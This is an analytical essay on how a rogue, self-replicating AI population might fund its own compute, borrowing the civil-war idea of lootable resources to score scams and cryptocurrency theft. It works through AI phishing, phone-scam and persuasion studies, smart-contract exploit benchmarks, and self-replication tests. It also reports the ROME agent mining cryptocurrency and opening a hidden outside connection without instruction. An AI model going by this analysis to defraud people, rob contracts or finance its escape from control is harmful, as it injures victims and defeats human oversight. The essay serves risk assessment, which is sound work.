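# Would money earned by autonomous AI work like lootable resources for rebels?

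## Lootable resources, rogue AI populations and how to compare them

A lootable resource is a valuable good that people with little capital or skill can extract and carry away. The usual example is a diamond in river gravel. The term is used in research on civil war, where economists and political scientists have tested since the late 1990s how a rebel group's income from gemstones, timber or drugs relates to the start, length and character of its war.

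AI safety researchers have a related worry, that AI systems nobody controls could pay for their own servers through fraud, theft, paid work or the use of other people's machines. Like rebels, such systems would need an income that their opponents could not easily cut off. How much of the research on rebels applies to AI depends on how closely these digital sources of income resemble river diamonds, and judging that requires definitions and measures that fit both.

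### Why the kind of income matters to rebels

Rebels need food, weapons and pay for their fighters throughout a war. During the Cold War, foreign governments often paid for these. When that support ended, rebels in Angola sold gemstones instead, and rebels in Cambodia sold gemstones and timber. Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, found that contraband (gemstones, timber and narcotics) helped to fund seven of the 92 wars that began between 1945 and 1988, and eight of the 36 that began later.

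What a group sells determines what it has to control. Diamonds show this because they are mined in two ways. Deep-mined diamonds sit in pipes of volcanic rock called kimberlite, and reaching them takes shafts, machinery, engineers and investors. River diamonds, which geologists call alluvial, have eroded out of such pipes and lie near the surface in riverbeds spread over large areas. They are small enough to swallow in an emergency, and according to *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (Snyder, 2004), a digger usually needs a pick, a shovel, a sieve and sweat. A commander who captures a deep mine probably cannot work it, but on a diamond river he can set people digging immediately.

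Statistical work gives this some support. Ross reviews a 2005 study by Lujala and colleagues that separated countries with deep-mined diamonds from countries with near-surface ones. Near-surface diamonds were associated with more ethnic wars, while deep-mined diamonds seemed to make such wars less likely. Diamond production of any sort had little effect on non-ethnic wars. How people get at the stones therefore seems to matter a good deal, since diamond wealth alone cannot fully explain these results.

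The evidence is thinner than the popular phrase "blood diamonds" suggests. Ross had data on only 12 civil wars in diamond-producing states. Contraband was the only resource measure he found to be robustly linked to the length of wars, and he was not persuaded that it makes them last longer. Some groups turned to contraband after their wars had begun, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Ross also reviews work by Humphreys, who found that diamond wealth tends to go with shorter wars because it helps one side win.

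### How Snyder, Ross and Le Billon define lootability

Snyder defines lootable wealth as high-value goods with low economic barriers to entry. A barrier to entry is anything someone must spend, know or own before they can start earning. Much of the literature he was answering used a looser definition, lucrative goods that are easy to transport. Deep-mined diamonds fit the looser definition but not Snyder's, because few people can afford to start mining them. Snyder focuses on entry because he wants to know who ends up with the money. Where anyone with a shovel can join in, a ruler cannot monopolise the trade and must bargain for a share or try to shut it down. He uses that bargain to explain why, in Sierra Leone and Burma, the same kinds of wealth accompanied stable rule in some periods and civil war in others.

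In an earlier chapter, *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds* (2003), Ross sorted resources by three properties. A resource is lootable if individuals or small teams of unskilled workers can easily extract and carry it, and obstructable if a few people with light weapons can block its transport. The third property is whether the resource is legal to trade internationally. River diamonds are lootable and hard to obstruct, since a courier can fly them out. Oil in a long pipeline is not lootable, because rebels cannot drill for it, but it is easy to obstruct, because a handful of them with explosives can stop the flow. An illegal trade tends to favour the rebels, because a government can openly sell timber or oil but will usually hesitate to sell cocaine.

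In *The Geography of “Resource Wars”*, Le Billon argues that the type of conflict linked to a resource depends largely on the resource's location. A point resource, such as a deep mine, occupies a small area and needs a lot of capital and few workers. A diffuse resource covers a wide area, and many people can work it with little equipment. Either kind may be near the centre of power or distant from it. Distance can be political as well as geographical, so diamonds in the territory of a people whom the government has shut out of politics count as distant. Le Billon associates resources that are both diffuse and distant with warlordism, with examples including the diamond fields of Angola and Sierra Leone.

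He also grades resources, while the other two mostly sort them into categories. His table of what rebel forces can reach has separate scores for exploiting a resource directly, stealing it and extorting money from whoever exploits it. River gems and minerals score high on all three. Price per kilogram predicts rather little about what rebels can live on. Diamonds in volcanic pipes fetched about $500,000 a kilogram in the 1990s, the top of the range for river gems, but they score low for exploitation and medium for theft and extortion. Timber fetched about ten cents a kilogram, yet it scores medium for exploitation and theft and high for extortion.

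These differences matter for onshore oil, which is not lootable by Snyder's definition. Le Billon rates it low for exploitation and high for extortion, because pipelines are long and their owners have a lot to lose. Colombia's ELN, a guerrilla group founded in 1964, survived partly on this kind of income. *Decisive Victories or Negotiated Settlements* (Graham 2011) describes how the group bombed oil pipelines, extorted money from companies and kidnapped people for ransom.

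Graham's master's thesis also ranks resources by the inputs needed to extract them, the demands of transporting them and the markets for selling them. The last criterion fills a gap in the older definitions, since a resource earns nothing without a buyer. In a footnote, Graham suggests that kidnapping could also count as highly lootable because it requires so little on all three counts. If that is right, as it seems to be, lootability describes a way of getting money more than a substance, and an analyst can score a scam or a cryptocurrency theft by the same criteria as a natural resource.

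### Rogue AI populations and autonomous earning

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that no human or organisation controls and that can start more copies. A copy is one installation of a model running on one server.

This definition doesn't depend on an AI's motive or origin. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses "rogue AI" only for a system that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals, but the server bill is the same whatever the goals are. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers both agents that break out of an ordinary service and agents that somebody releases on purpose, and either kind could end up beyond anyone's control.

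Most accounts of how a rogue AI population would survive include money. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four abilities an agent would need: getting hold of its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), installing them on new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to run the new copies, and keeping its access while evading human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar list that starts with earning money, and argues that copies that earn more efficiently would displace less efficient ones.

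Autonomous earning means that an AI system gets money or compute through its own actions, with no human directing the work. Compute is the processor time and memory a model needs to run. It counts as income because it is the main thing the money would buy, much as a rebel group that captures rifles doesn't have to buy them.

Many AI agents already earn money for someone else, which is different from earning money to support themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of independence. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and can end the agent's work by revoking its credentials. At the next level, the agent controls its own funds and its revenue covers its running costs. Angola's rebels had to make roughly this shift from sponsorship to self-funding when their Cold War patrons left.

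Who controls the wallet is a good test of which rung an agent is on. Qu and colleagues sketch three designs:

- All copies share a wallet with the developer, who can starve them by withdrawing the funds.
- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns.
- Each copy has a private wallet for its upkeep and pays part of any surplus to the developer.

Only the shared wallet clearly leaves a human in charge. The taxed design is harder to classify. If the developer collects a share but can no longer stop the copies, they are a beneficiary rather than an operator, and the population would count as rogue. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed designs to appear first because they reward the developer. If they are right, the earliest real cases will be hard to classify.

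By mid-October 2026 there was no public record of a rogue AI population that covered its own costs. In April, Qu and colleagues reported little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. In October the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, in *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had stressed that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist. The lack of a public record doesn't prove that no such population existed, since one that was good at hiding would leave little trace.

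The nearest thing to an incident is ROME, an experimental agent from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to, and was stopped after alarms went off. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, it used graphics processors set aside for its training and opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. The researchers attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outcomes, rather than to a decision to start earning money. ROME's developers paid to run it throughout, but the case shows that an agent can start a money-making activity that no one asked for.

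AI systems have come further in replicating themselves than in funding themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* judged in June 2026 that they could not yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, but that judgement already needs qualifying. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) cite earlier work in which agents scanned a network, broke into machines and copied model weights across a cluster of processors. In their own simplified tests at Anthropic, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), completed a full replication sequence.

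Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives details that temper that result. The targets were eight emulated Android devices with a debugging port left open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. The smaller open-weight models in the test could not complete the sequence on their own. Zhou and Freeman think that small models may match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, the test concerns spreading to machines that cost the intruder nothing, so it doesn't show whether an AI system could earn enough to rent a server.

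Evidence about the income of a rogue AI population therefore has to come from tests of single abilities, isolated incidents, and what human criminals and freelancers earn from the same activities. Each kind of evidence needs to be discounted differently, and it helps to choose the measures before looking at the numbers.

### Five measures of a source of income

The **cost of the first dollar** is Snyder's barrier to entry. Good evidence for it is an itemised account of the money, skill, tools, accounts and documents a newcomer needed before earning anything. The average costs of an established operation are a poor substitute. The barrier also depends on who is trying to enter. Snyder remarks that illegality keeps governments out of some trades that rebels can enter easily, since a state can't very well run a cocaine business. For an AI system, the difficult barrier is often the identity check,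 in which a firm verifies who its customer is. Many people pass it in minutes with a passport, which software does not have. The score has to reflect how hard entry is for the population being assessed, however easy or hard it is for a human.

**Portability** is how easily the group can move its takings, store them and exchange them for what it needs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to swap for goods and services. This may understate the difficulty of exchanging it. Diamonds are also very portable, yet Angola's rebels still relied on smugglers to take them into neighbouring countries and on a world market that had no certification scheme at the time to keep them out. Evidence of portability would trace the takings to something the group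 could use, which for a rogue AI population has to be compute, and show how much was lost along the way.

**Labour need** is the number of human hours and model hours behind each dollar. Graham says river diamonds take relatively little labour, while Le Billon puts them among the resources that can employ a large workforce. Both can be true, because one person can find one stone, but an income that supports an army takes thousands of people digging, and somebody has to feed, protect or coerce them. Model hours cost money too, because they use compute. Good evidence is a complete log of an activity, including failed attempts and any work a human quietly did to keep it going.

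**Exposure to interdiction.** Interdiction means stopping income before the group can spend it, by preventing the taking, freezing or recovering the money, or shutting down the copies. It covers both Ross's obstructability and Le Billon's geography. There are too many riverbeds to guard, but Snyder points out that rulers may still be able to close the trade routes. He also notes that open fields of coca or opium are easier to detect than a hidden methamphetamine laboratory. In the digital case, the rough equivalent of distance from the centre of power is distance from any company that can see the activity and stop it. The useful evidence is what share of the takings defenders stopped and how quickly, because the existence of a power to freeze funds is weak evidence of how often anyone uses it in time.

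**Size of the pool and how fast it depletes.** Le Billon puts the diamond revenue of UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, at up to $3 billion over the 1990s. He thinks the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone may have taken hundreds of millions of dollars in the same period. Such totals show that a pool is large, but not how the return changes as more people draw on it or as the price moves. Ross notes that 12 countries produced at least $100 worth of diamonds per inhabitant in 1966. By 1999, after a long collapse in prices, only two did, a drop that could have happened even if no stones had run out. An analyst would therefore want the yearly takings of everyone in the trade and some sign of whether the average taker is getting more or less.

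Scored from a rebel group's point of view, the two kinds of diamond look like this:

| Measure | River diamonds | Deep-mined diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first dollar | Very low: hand tools and access to gravel | Very high: shafts, machinery, investors |
| Portability | High | High, once the stones are above ground |
| Labour need | High, mostly unskilled | Low in numbers, high in skill |
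| Exposure to interdiction | Low at the river, higher on the trade routes | High: one fixed site that an army can guard |
| Size and depletion of the pool | Large and scattered; diggers exhaust one stretch and move to the next | Large and long-lasting, but mostly out of reach except by extortion |

The scores should not be added up or averaged, because one prohibitive score can cancel several good ones. Deep-mined diamonds are as portable as river diamonds and take fewer workers to extract, but a rebel group without capital can live off them only by threatening someone who can mine them. River diamonds score badly on labour need, yet they have paid for long wars because poor countries at war have many people who are willing or forced to dig. An analyst should ask whether the group has an easy way around each bad score.

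### Common scoring errors

Survival depends on the surviving share, the fraction of gross takings left after seizure, fees and conversion into compute, so counting only gross takings is misleading. UNITA's $3 billion is revenue, and we can't tell from it how much smugglers and dealers kept or what the rest bought. The same problem arises with AI earnings. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing over 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, running an agent around the clock for a week would cost $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 before paying for any other service.

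Another problem is that some revenue figures are simulated. Researchers sometimes attach dollar values to the tasks a model completes in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives agents the kind of projects freelancers sell online. An agent that passes has produced work an evaluator would accept, but no client has paid for it, and the agent has not had to find a client or pass an identity check. Qu and colleagues reasonably complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. A benchmark score is fair evidence of skill, and so of one part of the barrier to entry, but it should not be used to estimate income.

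Analysts also tend to overlook that a low barrier to entry helps a group's competitors as well as the group itself. Snyder's shovel is available to everybody, so small wildcat miners can start mining as easily as a rebel army can. Armed rebels can drive these competitors off the river or tax them. It is much less clear what a rogue AI population could do about its competitors, including human fraudsters who run the same open-weight models and have their own bank accounts and passports.

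## Judging income from scams

A rogue AI population that turned to fraud would join an established human trade. Victims, police and former scam workers have described that trade in some detail, and researchers have tested how well AI does parts of it. There is some evidence on all five measures, but no experiment has traced money from a victim to a rented server.

### The size of the pool

The main American count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports of online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, 26% more than in 2024, from just over a million complaints.

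Investment fraud and business email compromise made up 56% of the total. Investment fraud, in which people put money into fake or worthless schemes, took $8.65 billion, of which $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency. Business email compromise, in which someone breaks into or imitates an email account that a business trusts and redirects a payment, took $3.05 billion. The average loss per complaint was about $118,500 for investment fraud and $123,000 for business email compromise. At Qu and colleagues' figure of a dollar an hour, $118,500 would keep one copy running for more than 13 years if none of it were lost.

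Many victims never complain. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that fraud is often underreported but doesn't estimate by how much. It also cites the Federal Trade Commission's figure for investment scams in 2025, $7.9 billion, which is close to the FBI's. This only weakly confirms the FBI's figure, since the same person can complain to both agencies. The IC3 figures are also mostly American, with victims abroad accounting for less than $1.6 billion. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) cites a UN estimate of tens of billions of dollars a year for the scam industry centred on Southeast Asia.

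Other errors lead to overestimates, because scammers receive less than victims lose. Banks freeze some of the money, and scammers have to pay launderers. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks befriending someone and then proposes a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues found in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) that scammers often let victims withdraw real money early on to win their confidence.

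The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this and business email compromise for $30 million. The true figures are probably higher, since many victims don't realise that AI was involved. But people ran these scams and used AI as one of their tools, so the $893 million doesn't indicate what AI systems could earn alone.

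### What AI has achieved in experiments

Phishing means sending a message that impersonates someone trustworthy to get a click, a password or a payment. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities, in four groups. An ordinary scam email got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, and so did emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent without help. When a person checked and edited the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

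The AI emails cost about four cents each, whereas a person took about 34 minutes per target to do the same research and writing. The equal click rates are not quite a fair comparison of writing skill, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each message. The main advantage of automation is that it can tailor each message without those 34 minutes of human work.

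AI had been clearly worse a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT-4 got 30–44% of recipients to click, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. The samples differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement. More recent evidence points the same way, but it comes from ratings rather than clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails.

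A click isn't income. Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate the income with a simple model:

expected revenue per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × size of the payment

The calculation uses a click rate of 53.8%, a payment rate of 2.35% and a payment of $136. Multiplying these gives about $1.72 per email, against direct costs of five cents. At that rate, a copy could pay a weekly server bill of $168 with the income from about 100 emails.

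Heiding and colleagues accept that their model probably overstates the profits from fraud. Its payment rate is the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn website visitors into customers, and its click rate comes from people who had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into cash. An email would still cover its direct costs if the true revenue were 20 times lower, but not if it were 50 times lower. Nobody knows the real rates well enough to rule out either.

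In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), AI agents completed 36% of test phone scams, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. Success rates for individual scams ranged from 20% to 60%. For many of the scams, most failures came from misheard words, such as a username, and later speech systems may well make fewer of these errors. The success rate measures whether an agent completed every step, so it is weak evidence of how many wary strangers would go along with the scam. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites other controlled experiments in which automated callers obtained sensitive information at substantial rates.

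Investment fraud usually takes longer than an email or a call. Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial in which each participant exchanged messages with a person and an AI agent, believing both were people. Of the 32 participants who started, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the AI, and about ten of them (46%) installed an app it recommended, compared with about four (18%) for the human partner. The app was harmless and nobody paid anything. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who may have been much less persuasive than experienced scammers.

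*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used real money and much stronger human opponents. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

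This is better evidence than an app download, but it still differs from fraud because the appeal was honest, the charity was real and the money was a small windfall. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. That may not matter to a scammer who needs only one payment, but romance-baiting depends on trust that lasts for weeks.

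Another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggests that the AI's advantage comes from sending long messages almost instantly. When it could do so, it was more persuasive on political issues than elite debaters who had practised against it. When it had to write messages of human length at human speed, the two sides tied. An AI posing as a person has to keep to roughly those limits. Gressel and colleagues' agent did and still beat its human rivals, but they were far less skilled than the elite debaters. An AI posing as a person is therefore probably about as persuasive as a skilled human, and running many copies of it costs much less than hiring many people.

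Experiments will probably never measure the income from a scam directly, because no ethics board would let researchers take people's savings. Experiments do show that a lack of skill with words is no longer much of a barrier to running scams.

The remaining entry costs are small for a human. People interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said a purchased identity for a social media profile costs $70–$100 and a copied investment website a little over $200. Heiding and colleagues valued the 260 hours they would need to build their phishing tool at about $16,120, but a capable agent might write such a tool itself. Accounts would probably be harder for an agent to get than tools. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the platforms used to reach people have verification systems, which may get stricter as AI improves.

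### The work that people still do

Scam compounds show how much labour this trade takes when people do it. They are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold workers and make them run scams. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of trafficking victims from dozens of countries, and documents torture and sexual abuse. Summaries of the UN report differ on how many workers are forced to be there. DevelopmentAid's *UN report reveals torture and forced scams in Southeast Asia’s cyber compounds* reports that around 300,000 people work in scam centres, while JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’* reports that at least 300,000 are forced to work in them.

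Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years. Dividing that by four years and 300,000 workers gives about $62,500 per worker per year. The dollar and worker totals come from different counts, so this is only a rough guide. But an AI copy that costs $8,760 a year to run could earn far less than a human worker and still cover its server bill.

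Most of this labour is conversation. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% persuaded victims to pay, laundered the proceeds, ran the computer systems and managed everyone else.

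Scammers already use AI for the scripted work. All 34 insiders who discussed AI in interviews from late 2024 onwards said that scam operations used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam run entirely by AI. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than commercial models. That comparison matters less for a rogue AI population, which has no trafficked workers to use instead and only needs to earn more than it spends.

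Insiders also said that syndicates give the final stage to senior staff, since one mistake there can waste weeks of work. The syndicates were judging risk when models were weaker, so their choice doesn't show that AI can't do the job. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation result suggests that it can ask for money.

Owning the account that receives a bank transfer is harder to automate, because banks open accounts for identifiable people and companies. Scammers can sometimes get around this without a willing accomplice by using another victim's account. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri received a fake email about a property purchase and wired more than $1.3 million to the account it named. The FBI learned that the account's owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

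A persuasive AI system might find account holders in the same way, so needing people would not necessarily stop it. But the account was a weak point for the scammers. The bank froze it, and the FBI found that other victims had sent money there too. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze alerted the bank, and the sender's bank recalled the money.

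### How much money banks and police stop

When a victim reports a transfer quickly enough, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. In 2025 the team did this in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States. Subtracting the domestic cases from the total gives about 52% for international transfers.

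These rates are weak evidence about scams in general, because they cover only cases in which the team asked for a freeze. The $679 million frozen was about 3% of all losses reported to IC3. Even if all of it had come from business email compromise, which it had not, it would have been only 22% of the losses from that fraud.

Whether scammers keep the money depends heavily on how victims pay. Bank transfers made up 86% of the payments that victims of business email compromise reported, whereas cryptocurrency made up 72% in investment fraud. CyberScoop reports the same pattern. Bank recalls therefore threaten income from business email compromise much more than income from investment fraud, although some companies can freeze cryptocurrency too.

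Some scams are stopped before the victim pays. In 2025 an FBI programme called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know it was a scam. The FBI estimates the programme saved them $226 million, about 3% of that year's losses to such fraud. Banks and email providers stop other attempts that never lead to a complaint, so the IC3 figures can't measure the total effect of prevention.

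Police also raid call centres and compounds. Joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025. A rogue AI population would have no such buildings to raid, though its servers and receiving accounts would still be exposed. Gressel and colleagues list resilience to raids among the reasons for syndicates to automate.

### Whether cheap scams crowd one another out

If scams become almost free to run, more people will run them, and each scam may earn less. Victims have limited savings and attention, and people and banks grow more suspicious after failed attempts. Enough competition would push the return on an attempt down to its cost. A rogue AI population with higher costs than human fraudsters would then make no profit, however much scams brought in overall.

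The FBI's figures allow a partial test. If crowding were severe, the average loss per complaint might fall as complaints rose. Dividing losses by complaints gives these averages:

| Kind of fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in complaints, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 | +84% |
| Business email compromise | $137,100 | $129,200 | $123,000 | +15% |
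| Confidence and romance | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 | +30% |

There has been no general collapse in average losses. The average loss to investment scams fell by 14% in 2025, when complaints rose by 52%, but it was still slightly above its 2023 level. Average losses fell steadily for business email compromise and rose for romance fraud. Total losses kept growing while scammers were adopting AI, which counts against the idea that the total money available to scammers is running out.

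But crowding would probably first increase the number of messages a scammer has to send for each success, and people who ignore a message rarely file a complaint. IC3 could record the same average loss whether one person in a thousand responded or one in a hundred thousand. An AI population uses compute on every attempt, so that difference could determine whether fraud is profitable for it.

The evidence on whether wariness protects people is also mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so suspicion of AI may not help much. Software filters do better against some scams. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real mail. But the three moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues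 tried flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, which mostly looked like friendly chat. Crowding and better filters therefore seem more likely to make mass phishing unprofitable than slow investment fraud.

### Scores and the closest rebel resource

From the point of view of a rogue AI population, the two largest kinds of fraud score as follows:

| Measure | Investment and romance fraud | Business email compromise |
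|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first dollar | Low in money, medium for software that needs accounts and identities | Medium: also needs a bank account in somebody's name |
| Portability | High when victims pay in cryptocurrency | Low to medium: the money arrives in a named account |
| Labour need | High, but mostly conversation that AI can do | Probably low for messages, but a person must usually hold the account |
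| Exposure to interdiction | Low to medium | Medium: banks can freeze much of the money if victims act fast |
| Size and depletion of the pool | Very large and growing, with unknown returns per attempt | Large, with a slowly falling average loss |

Scams seem comparable to kidnapping, which Graham suggested might count as highly lootable, because both depend on a victim or a family handing over money. But a kidnapper must seize and guard each hostage, while a scammer can approach thousands of people with little effort and drop those who don't respond.

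River diamonds are a closer match for scam income. In both cases the tools are cheap, the wealth is scattered over a huge area, and taking a lot of it has required many workers, often under coercion. AI can now do most of that work in scams. Getting the money out is still difficult, as it was for Angola's rebels, who needed smugglers to get their diamonds to a buyer. Business email compromise relies on an account holder to receive the money and pass it on, and that person may be a stranger who alerts the bank as soon as something seems wrong.

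## Judging income from cryptocurrency theft

An AI system that stole cryptocurrency would not need a bank account in somebody's name, and getting one is the hardest part of business email compromise to automate. For some thefts, it would not have to deal with people at all. The evidence on income is also more direct than it is for scams, because researchers have had AI agents rob copies of real targets and counted the simulated takings. But thieves stole most of the money taken in 2025 and 2026 using methods that these tests don't cover.

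### Why anyone can rob a flawed smart contract

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency by fixed rules. Some contracts run exchanges, lend money or issue new currencies, and these services are together called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Anyone can send a contract an instruction, and the network carries it out if the rules allow it, without checking who sent it or why.

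Sometimes a smart contract's rules allow more than the developer intended. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million of other people's money from Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting a mistake in how it rounded numbers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues use this example in the December 2025 study that introduced SCONE-bench, a test of how well AI agents can steal from smart contracts. The thief needed no password, accomplice or identity document. Balances are public, and the code often is too. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 thefts from smart contracts since 2020, and the source code was public in 79% of them.

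For this kind of theft, the main expense before earning the first dollar is therefore finding a flaw. The thief also needs a little cryptocurrency, because networks charge a fee for each transaction. Some thefts also require a large sum, though thieves can often borrow it for the length of a single transaction. SCONE-bench leaves out these costs because it starts each agent with a million units of the network's own currency.

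### How well agents exploit known flaws

Xiao and colleagues gathered 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of each theft, and gave an AI agent an hour to find the flaw and take the money. Ten models had eight attempts each. Together they stole a simulated $550.1 million from 207 of the contracts.

The models may have remembered some of these thefts, since they train on detailed published accounts of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together robbed 19 of them, for at most $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of that sum, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. The size of a theft depended mainly on how much the contract held, and hardly at all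 on how complicated its code was.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a similar test, built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the test's exploit tasks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Most of the 117 flaws in EVMbench come from public competitions that pay programmers to find mistakes in contracts. OpenAI accepts that widely used contracts receive more scrutiny and may be harder to rob.

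OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, objected that the models had probably seen many of the competition reports in training. It also checked the newest part of the data and judged four "high-severity" flaws to be invalid because the attacks described do not work. Memorisation is the more serious objection, because an agent passes an exploit task only by draining the contract, so an invalid flaw could lower its score but hardly raise it.

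*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested AI agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model used, to rule out memorisation. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws it was graded on. But none of the five agents that tried to exploit the flaws made a profit on any of the 22, even with six hours for each. They mostly read code and checked balances without settling on a plan, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the necessary steps together.

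This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 robbed 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves had hit after its training data ended. Peng and colleagues' five agents included its successor, Opus 4.6. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. Xiao and colleagues supplied the source code, a tool for working out how to sell stolen tokens, the million units of currency and eight attempts, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather more for themselves and had one attempt at each theft. A rogue AI population could build its own tools and try as often as it could afford, so its position would be closer to the one Xiao and colleagues tested, except that it would not be given the currency. AI companies published the high scores, while the low ones came from researchers with ties to a blockchain security firm.

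Later models have done better. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reran SCONE-bench at Anthropic with 12 thefts that took place after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulation, while the next best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. That estimate is fragile because, with only 12 contracts, exploiting one more rich target can add millions of dollars to a model's total.

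In June, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on 200 past thefts and took $57.4 million in simulation, at $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case, and it is an open-weight model, so a rogue AI population could run it without first stealing its files. Huang and colleagues had told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, so the test provides little evidence of how well agents search for flaws. Still, the results suggest that Peng and colleagues' zero was due to their set-up and the models available in early March.

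Obtaining GPT-5.5's $57.4 million cost about $478, at $2.39 per case. No real thief could expect such a return, because someone had already found every flaw on the list. A thief looking for new flaws also has to pay to search all the contracts that turn out to be sound.

### A profit of $218 on new contracts

Xiao and colleagues measured that search cost in October 2025. They started with the 9.4 million contracts added to the Binance Smart Chain blockchain over six months. They kept those that issued a recently traded token, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. OpenAI's API fees for GPT-5's search were $3,476.

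$3,694 in takings − $3,476 in fees = $218

The $218 profit was 5.9% of the takings, so losing about 6% of the takings to seizure, fees or conversion would have erased the profit. At Qu and colleagues' figure of a dollar an hour, $218 would pay to run one copy of the AI for nine days.

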